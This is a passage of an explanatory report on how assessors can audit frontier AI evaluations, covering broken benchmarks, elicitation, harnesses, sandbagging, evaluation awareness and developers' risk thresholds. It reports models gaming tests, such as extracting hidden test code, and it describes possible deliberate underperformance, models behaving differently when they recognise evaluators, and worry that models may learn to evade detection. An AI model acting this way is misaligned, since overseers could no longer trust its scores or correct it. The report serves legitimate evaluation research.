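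The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix with a different name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests also covered two others.

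The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a model had trouble with. It comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. Progress had slowed in the previous six months, and a reader could easily have mistaken the benchmark's limits for limits of the models.

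OpenAI also found that scores could be too high, because the problems and their solutions are public and models can be trained on them. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it used information from the software's release notes to identify a requirement that the task did not state.

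Overly strict tests make a model look weaker than it is, while a model trained on the answers looks stronger. These errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score is poor evidence that a benchmark is sound. Overly strict tests are usually the bigger worry for safety decisions, because they can make a dangerous model score below the risk threshold.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. Researchers who worked with AI agents confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4 per cent of all 731), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, confirmed 249 (34.1 per cent). From these results OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the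 benchmark is broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would score 70 per cent, so at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix can pass. Copying may also explain some of the passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

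The 30 per cent figure is OpenAI's own estimate, and OpenAI competes on these benchmarks. An informal audit of the whole set, mentioned in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. That range excludes tasks that are too easy to pass, which the "broken" category includes. The two audits roughly agree that the problem is large.

Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble, although correct answers should be easier to define in mathematics. In June 2026 Epoch AI published an update to FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

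None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can help make a weapon, so the audits don't establish that a third of biology questions are broken. Many of SWE-bench's faults arose because programmers had written its tests for colleagues who already knew the context. Biologists who write questions specifically for an evaluation may avoid this problem. The audits do show that a benchmark can pass an expert review, become an industry standard and still have serious faults in a large share of its items.

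They also bear directly on some safety decisions, since OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its safety framework. Keeping the questions in biological and chemical tests private makes models less likely to have trained on them, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes the way the LessWrong commenter could with SWE-bench Pro.

An assessor with access to a private benchmark would have specialists answer a random sample of questions before seeing the official answers, and read some of the model's attempts, including ones marked correct. If the specialists checked 50 random questions and found no faults, the assessor could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 6 per cent of the questions were faulty, provided the specialists could recognise a fault. Reviewers may not always agree. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers and the agent reviews differed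 by 49 tasks.

When a developer removes bad questions from a benchmark, its choice of which questions to review can affect the score. Corrections will mostly raise the score if the developer reviews only questions the model failed, and mostly lower it if the developer reviews only questions the model passed. The assessor should ask how the developer chose which questions to review and compare the scores before and after the corrections.

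### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer separate them or rule out dangerous capabilities. A low score on an easy test can be good evidence that a model is not dangerous, because a model that fails the easy steps will probably fail the hard ones. A high score on the same test is much less informative, because the model may be only slightly better than the test requires, or far better.

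METR's work on time horizons shows how this happens. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR gives models many tasks, times people on the same ones, and estimates the length at which a model starts to fail. This requires tasks that the model can't do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A developer could truthfully quote any number in that range, and a threshold of 24 hours would fall well inside it.

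The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, but test designers have trouble keeping up with AI progress. A forecaster who works at METR wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering predictions they had made for 2026 in January already felt much too conservative a month later. New tasks also make it harder to compare new models with older ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that when METR changed its task set that January, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. Developers could help by keeping old models accessible to assessors.

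*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published in November 2026, presents results on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

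METR also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these are far from saturated and probably closer to real research. But people have to mark them, and two markers may disagree about whether an evaluation is useful. An assessor who wants criteria that everyone would apply the same way may have to accept less realistic tests.

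Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate, since few people will spend a week on a task to provide a comparison. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, some of which METR had estimated because nobody had completed the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92.

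An assessor could therefore put more trust in a claim about the pace of progress than in a claim that a model is just under a fixed threshold. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. The assessor would want to see how many tasks the model consistently failed and whether the developer compared its threshold with the top of the confidence interval or only with the central estimate. It should also ask what result would have counted as alarming. If the model has passed every task, the developer can treat it as dangerous, build harder tests or turn to other evidence, such as a survey of its staff. The developer would still not know how far the model's ability extends beyond the hardest task.

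### What a score says about real work

Even a benchmark with sound questions and plenty of room for higher scores can measure the wrong thing. This is the problem of construct validity. Time horizons illustrate it well because they can now be compared with figures from real work. OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its agents could complete 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The METR update, by contrast, concerns tasks that take roughly a work week.

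In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He says evaluators need tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, so they end up with clear-cut ones, while real work is messier. Lee similarly argues that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

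The comparison is inexact because OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take, and its agents had to cope with the company's own systems and code, which METR's tasks don't involve. METR may well be measuring performance on self-contained tasks accurately, in which case the mistake is to read its horizon as a measure of research work in general. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that every measure of AI capability is related to capability itself but not identical to it, and that no scale exists on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement.

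To check validity, an assessor would ask what evidence connects the score to the harm. For a quiz about laboratory work, the best evidence might be a study in which novices tried a harmless procedure with help from different models, to see whether the models with higher scores helped them more. If the developer has only its experts' opinion, the assessor can report that and examine their reasons. Some doubt about validity will always remain, because nobody can test the feared harm itself.

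If a developer discounts an alarming score by citing the gap between benchmarks and real work, the assessor should ask whether anyone has measured that gap for this model, and how recently. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, the estimated success rate was 23 per cent in March 2026 and had doubled by October.

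## Checking how hard the model was tested

A developer can choose sound benchmarks in advance, publish every result and still report scores that are too low, because its testers didn't try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. A model that solves a problem honestly has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have run out of time, lacked a tool or misunderstood the instructions. A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability, and it doesn't show how much higher the true level is. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't describe how the testers drew out that ability.

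A model's score is a lower bound on its ability only if the model did not cheat or memorise the answers. Either can raise the score above the model's ability, so an assessor has to look for overestimates as well as underestimates.

### What testers can change

Rewording the prompt is the easiest way for testers to try to get better performance from a model. They can add a worked example or tell the model to check its answer before submitting it. Wording can also have unwanted effects. METR (2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, said it believed that the prompts and the exact task instructions could influence how often a model cheats.

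Changing the tools and the harness can matter much more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a harness that saves progress and retries failed actions, which may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler harness. Memory is a common problem on long tasks, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once and may lose its early findings. Some harnesses prevent this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary.

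Testers also decide how much computing power the model may use, usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, AI Security Institute, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with unusually large budgets. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On SWE-bench Pro, where testers already allow up to about 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so a budget that was adequate for last year's model may understate what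 this year's can do.

Testers might change the model itself by training it on correct answers to similar tasks, to see whether it performs better once it has been shown what they want. This doesn't always work. For example, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a model might do better with an inhuman strategy than by imitating human demonstrations. Others may also improve the model after testing, particularly if they steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. METR (2024) therefore suggested adding a safety margin to test results.

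Malicious users may get around a model's refusals, so testers must either use a version that doesn't refuse or break the safeguards themselves. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many samples were compromised by refusals.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. AISI works from a checklist of good practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for justifying its level of effort, because its policy listed prompting, extra training and tool use but didn't connect them to the effort a likely attacker would make.

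### Trying the same task again

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent in ten attempts and about 90 per cent in 22. A score of 10 per cent may therefore be reassuring only if an attacker gets a single try. An attacker who can keep trying would need ten attempts on average, so at $5 per attempt, a success would cost about $50. OpenAI recommends considering this expected cost per success in reports, as well as the success rate.

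Real attempts are not independent when the 10 per cent is an average over many tasks. Some tasks are easy for the model and others are beyond it, so a model that has failed a task nine times will probably fail it again. In each row of the table below, the model solves 10 per cent of tasks at the first attempt, but repeated attempts raise that share by very different amounts.

| How the 10 per cent arises | Solved within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 |
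|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a 10% chance on every task. | 10% | 65% | Over 99% |
| It has a 20% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest. | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| It always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest. | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula overestimates success whenever success rates differ between tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that success on individual problems followed the formula, while the average across problems rose far more slowly. An assessor therefore needs the success rate on each task, because the average can't show what an attacker would gain by trying again. Attempts can also share a cause of failure. A broken tool can make all of them fail, and a model that continues in the same session may build on an earlier mistake.

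The same correlation limits how much an assessor can learn about the average score by repeating tasks. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey research, where people in one household tend to give similar answers. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same problem, n attempts are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a ρ of 0.1, a hundred attempts are worth about nine, and no number of attempts is worth more than ten. An assessor with money for more runs will often learn more from new tasks.

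Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out quickly whether the attack worked. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols may not know which is right, and choosing the model's most common answer won't help if that answer is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues found that further submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was correct, but 9.3 when they weren't. An assessor should ask which condition is closer to the attacker's, since a developer could justify testing under either.

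### Two results that changed with the method

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. It provides an unusually clear example of how much a harness can matter, though it doesn't measure anything dangerous. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day the model launched in September 2026. The report gives the model's scores and costs under two harnesses.

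| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Under the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction. These changes raised the best score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent, at a lower cost. ARC Prize considers the standard harness fairer for comparing companies' models, because it gives them all the same minimal interface, and the adapter better for finding out what Astra can do with the features OpenAI designed for it.

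TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, offers a way to decide which score to use. An evaluator should first state what claim the test is meant to support:

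- To claim that a model can do something, the evaluator should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a fixed set of them.
- To claim that safeguards hold, the evaluator should test them against the strongest credible attack, including any custom harness the attacker might build.

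For a dangerous ability, the developer usually needs evidence of the most the model can do. A score from a minimal harness may be a fair comparison with last year's model and still be poor evidence that the new one is harmless. OpenAI is strict about this in principle. It calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure", and wants evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with the token budget. Its example is an AI Security Institute test of hacking ability, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off.

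The playbook is sensible, but it is OpenAI's advice to outsiders on how to test OpenAI's models. It asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, the company's own coding product. That probably helps, because users work with the model there, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how its models are tested. "Strongest credible" also doesn't specify when to stop. An assessor should hold OpenAI's internal tests to the same reporting rules. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers found "barely any details" in Astra's system card about the method behind an internal test of how often the model invents facts.

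The result of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

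| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each method has a drawback. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with an ability the model never showed. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but it based that judgment on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks.

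Cheating also affected METR's result for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI says the first estimate of about 13 hours fell to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. If the threshold had been 10 hours, the model would have exceeded it on the first estimate but not on the second.

### What an assessor could do

Reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, is a good place to start. An assessor can see whether a tool crashed, whether the model refused or hit a time limit, and whether it passed tasks legitimately. A transcript can run to millions of tokens, so assessors would have to read a sample and probably use another AI model to sort the rest. They would also need the model's full reasoning, which ordinary users may see only in summary. Assessors can't tell from a transcript what the model would have done with a tool it wasn't given.

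Repeating a sample of tests is a more direct check on the developer's figures. Each full run in the ARC-AGI-3 table cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, so a random tenth of the tasks should cost roughly $1,700 to $5,000. If a model passes about half its tasks, rerunning 40 of them gives an estimate that could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low. A rerun of that size would expose an invented score but not a slightly inflated one. An assessor who uses the developer's harness and prompts also repeats any weakness in them, so a matching result shows only that the developer reported its test accurately.

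An assessor can plot the score against the budget to see whether a larger budget would have raised the score. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope at the end of such curves by subtracting the score at half the maximum budget from the score at the full budget, then dividing by log10(2), which is about 0.3. This gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, and they called growth weak if the gain was less than one percentage point. A score that rises from 50 to 53 per cent when the budget doubles has a slope of about 10 points, so it is not close to levelling off. On one set of hacking tasks, all ten models they tested still had slopes above one point at the largest budget, 50 million tokens.

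The large runs are expensive, but drawing the curve from them costs almost nothing. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes how to do this by applying lower budgets to finished runs and counting only the successes that fall within each one. A flat curve is easy to misread. It may have flattened because of a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, and even without these it shows only that a larger budget doesn't help with the same setup. Under the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra's gains were shrinking at the three highest levels of effort, and an assessor might have guessed that its limit was somewhere in the sixties, but it reached 96.7 per cent using the other harness with no reasoning effort.

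A second team can catch inadequate testing by trying to beat the developer's score. If it succeeds by a wide margin without cheating, the original testers did too little. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with ARC Prize's results. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

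The developer had the advantage here because it knew how it had trained the model. An outside team would usually know less and have less time. In its early account, the AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for tests with tailored elicitation and several weeks for the most thorough ones. If the outside team fails to beat the developer's score, that may only mean both teams missed the same technique. Guidance from the developer would make the outside team more effective, but also more likely to repeat the developer's approach.

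An assessor could turn these checks into a stopping rule. The parties might agree beforehand that testing is sufficient if doubling the budget adds less than one point to the score and a second team, given two weeks, raises it by less than five points. Different assessors could apply that rule and reach similar conclusions. The figures would be somewhat arbitrary, and meeting them would show only that this amount of extra effort did not raise the model's score much.

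### When the model recognises the test

All these checks assume that the model is trying. That assumption is less safe if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Researchers have begun to measure this with benchmarks such as *EvalDetectBench* (2026). A model that is aware of a test might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately underperform (sandbagging), for example because a high score could lead the developer to restrict it. Before drawing conclusions from its own audits, Anthropic therefore asks whether the model behaves in an audit as it would outside one.

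OpenAI describes a test for sandbagging that Apollo Research ran on GPT-5.5. Apollo made it clear to the model that high scores might block its release or lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control version. It may have answered correctly partly because it suspected that Apollo was looking for sandbagging.

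Deliberate underperformance can be very hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Better prompts didn't consistently bring out the hidden abilities, and harmless quirks made honest models look suspicious. Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in the models that were hiding it, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

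This is fairly good news for a developer that wants an accurate score, because it can train the model on the task without first deciding whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on models that start sandbagging on their own than on models trained to sandbag. An assessor could reasonably attest that it had looked for underperformance by stated methods and found none, but it could not attest that there was none.

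Open misbehaviour can be a better sign than no misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it. METR wrote that it may become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional pre-release test can't settle whether they have, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

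An assessor's own name can also affect the results. In August 2026 Transluce published a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, who gave Claude models the same tasks while changing the apparent user. They used 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
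- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the general American public.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can pass the user's email address to the model, so the researchers put the identity in that address, a folder name and a memory file. The model then worked through about 100 items in each of four tasks: predicting how it would act in a dilemma, estimating its chance of solving a hard question, grading an answer, and responding to requests that might be harmful.

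Compared with the general public, well-known AI figures made the model 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale and used reasoning 4 points more often when predicting its behaviour. These average effects are small but highly statistically significant, and some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, the model's confidence in its predicted behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious.

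The researchers then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence than they did with ordinary users. The drop was statistically significant for 16. Reading the models' reasoning would rarely have revealed the cause. In the main experiment, the reasoning mentioned a possible test in 1.5 per cent of trials and recognising the user in 0.84 per cent. When shown Askell's name, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30 per cent of its reasoning records, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 per cent. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, said in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

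The study by Zhong and colleagues gives assessors a reason to run part of every test under an ordinary name and compare the results, which would take little extra work. Embedded evaluators may need to do this more than most, since an account at the developer could identify them. The study doesn't show that models hide dangerous abilities from assessors, because it asked the model how likely it was to solve a problem and didn't check whether it solved fewer. Early trials also found no effect on some tasks with clearer answers.

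Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that assessors must find a way to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Records of real use would be one source of such samples. Steinhardt objected that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate problems. His objection is strong for dangerous abilities, because few users ever ask for help with a weapon, and a developer can't wait for such a request to find out what the model would do.

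## Checking how thresholds are set

The score from even a well-run test means little without a threshold to compare it with, and the developer usually sets the threshold too. In the hypothetical biological weapons case, a model that scores 45 per cent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting needs extra safeguards if the threshold is 40 per cent, but not if it is 50. An assessor therefore has to ask how the threshold was set.

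### Three decisions behind one number

A developer setting a threshold decides how much risk is acceptable, which level of ability would create that much risk, and which test result would show that a model has reached that level. It makes all three decisions even if it writes down only the test result.

Suppose 50 novices try to carry out a biological attack each year, and people will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model enables one of them to succeed. The model can then add at most about 1 in 50,000 to each novice's chance of success. If 500 novices try, the limit becomes ten times stricter, at 1 in 500,000, even though the acceptable risk is the same. The capability threshold therefore depends on how many novices try, which nobody knows well.

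No realistic experiment could detect a difference that small, so the developer has to choose an indicator, such as the troubleshooting score at which its experts think a novice would start to get that much help. The experts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Better evidence would improve some of these decisions. Crime records might help to estimate how many people attempt an attack, and a study with novices might show how the troubleshooting score relates to real help, but neither would show whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is too high. An assessor who sees only a 50 per cent cutoff can't tell whether it is high because the developer tolerates a lot of risk, believes that attackers are rare, or considers the test easy.

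### How OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes OpenAI's safety framework, introduced two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

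OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Deciding what risk is acceptable also requires a limit on the probability of such harm, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is unclear what probability OpenAI would accept. A limit of 1 in 100 would require a very different threshold from a limit of 1 in a million.

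Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It meets the threshold for novel weapons if it could replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

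Anthropic suggests judging what the team could do without the model by imagining a world in which the best available AI models are those of 2023. This is better than comparing each model with "existing tools", because small gains from one model to the next can't add up unnoticed. However, Anthropic hasn't quantified "significantly help" in the threshold for known weapons.

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably involve automation. Doubling means that capabilities improve as much in one year as they would normally improve in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years at that pace would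 bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled in speed if it achieves that gain in one year. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, because progress doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to research input.

The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change.

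One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement instead requires a generation of progress to take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. The companies are measuring somewhat different things, but a factor of two and a factor of five are still far apart, and neither company could show by testing that its number is right.

Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, so it leaves the choice of indicators largely open and relies on written arguments for safety. This is understandable because models quickly outgrow benchmarks, but it gives an assessor fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

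### Ruling out a capability

Suppose the cutoff is a 50 per cent success rate and the model passes 20 of 50 tasks. Its score of 40 per cent is below the line. But those 50 tasks are only a sample of the ones the developer could have set, and another 50 might have given a different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If p is the score, n the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its limits are

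(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The interval runs from about 28 to 54 per cent. It includes the 50 per cent threshold, so the test does not rule out that the model's true success rate is at or above it.

With 50 tasks, the interval includes 50 per cent whenever the model passes between 19 and 31 of them, so the result doesn't show whether the true pass rate is above or below 50 per cent. Using more tasks narrows the interval. If the model passed 40 of 100, the upper limit would be 49.8 per cent. If it scored 45 per cent, the developer would need nearly 400 tasks to bring the upper limit below 50 per cent.

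The burden of proof determines what happens when the result is unclear. The table compares three rules for adding safeguards, assuming that a dangerous model would pass 60 per cent of all such tasks and a safer one would pass 40 per cent.

| When the developer adds safeguards | Passes needed, out of 50 | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of restricting the safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
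| Only if the test shows that the model is above the line | 32 or more | 66% | Under 0.1% |
| If the score reaches the line | 25 or more | 6% | 10% |
| Unless the test rules out the line | 19 or more | Under 0.1% | 66% |

The model that passed 20 tasks gets safeguards only if the developer has to rule out that it has reached the threshold. The best rule depends on how bad an attack would be and how much people lose when a developer restricts a useful model. Choosing the burden of proof is therefore partly a decision about acceptable risk, not a purely statistical one.

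The same is true of the confidence level. An 80 per cent interval for the same result runs from about 32 to 49 per cent, so a developer using it could claim to have ruled out the line. An assessor should check that the developer chose the confidence level before it saw the score.

The interval accounts only for chance in the sample of tasks, not for faulty questions or weak elicitation. When the AI Security Institute gave models ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath, their scores rose by almost 12 points on average. A gain of that size would take this model from 40 to about 52 per cent. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That is a sensible use of their time, but repeating the same 50 tasks can't show how the model would do on others.

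The burden of proof mattered for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations.

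OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so waiting for proof could have meant more than three weeks of work under weaker controls. An assessor would want to know what evidence led OpenAI from "cannot rule out" to a designation. It would also have to explain to readers that OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model that reaches the highest threshold if the leadership judges the safeguards sufficient.

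Anthropic's twofold threshold raised a similar problem in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate neither established a doubling nor ruled one out. But under Anthropic's definition, the threshold is met if the company expects a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models.

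In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model and the prospectus covers the progress Anthropic expects to make. An assessor who vouched for only one statement could mislead readers.

### How the frameworks score

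*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, graded the published promises of twelve companies. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Each of these four areas counts equally. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, and two others reviewed them. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider".

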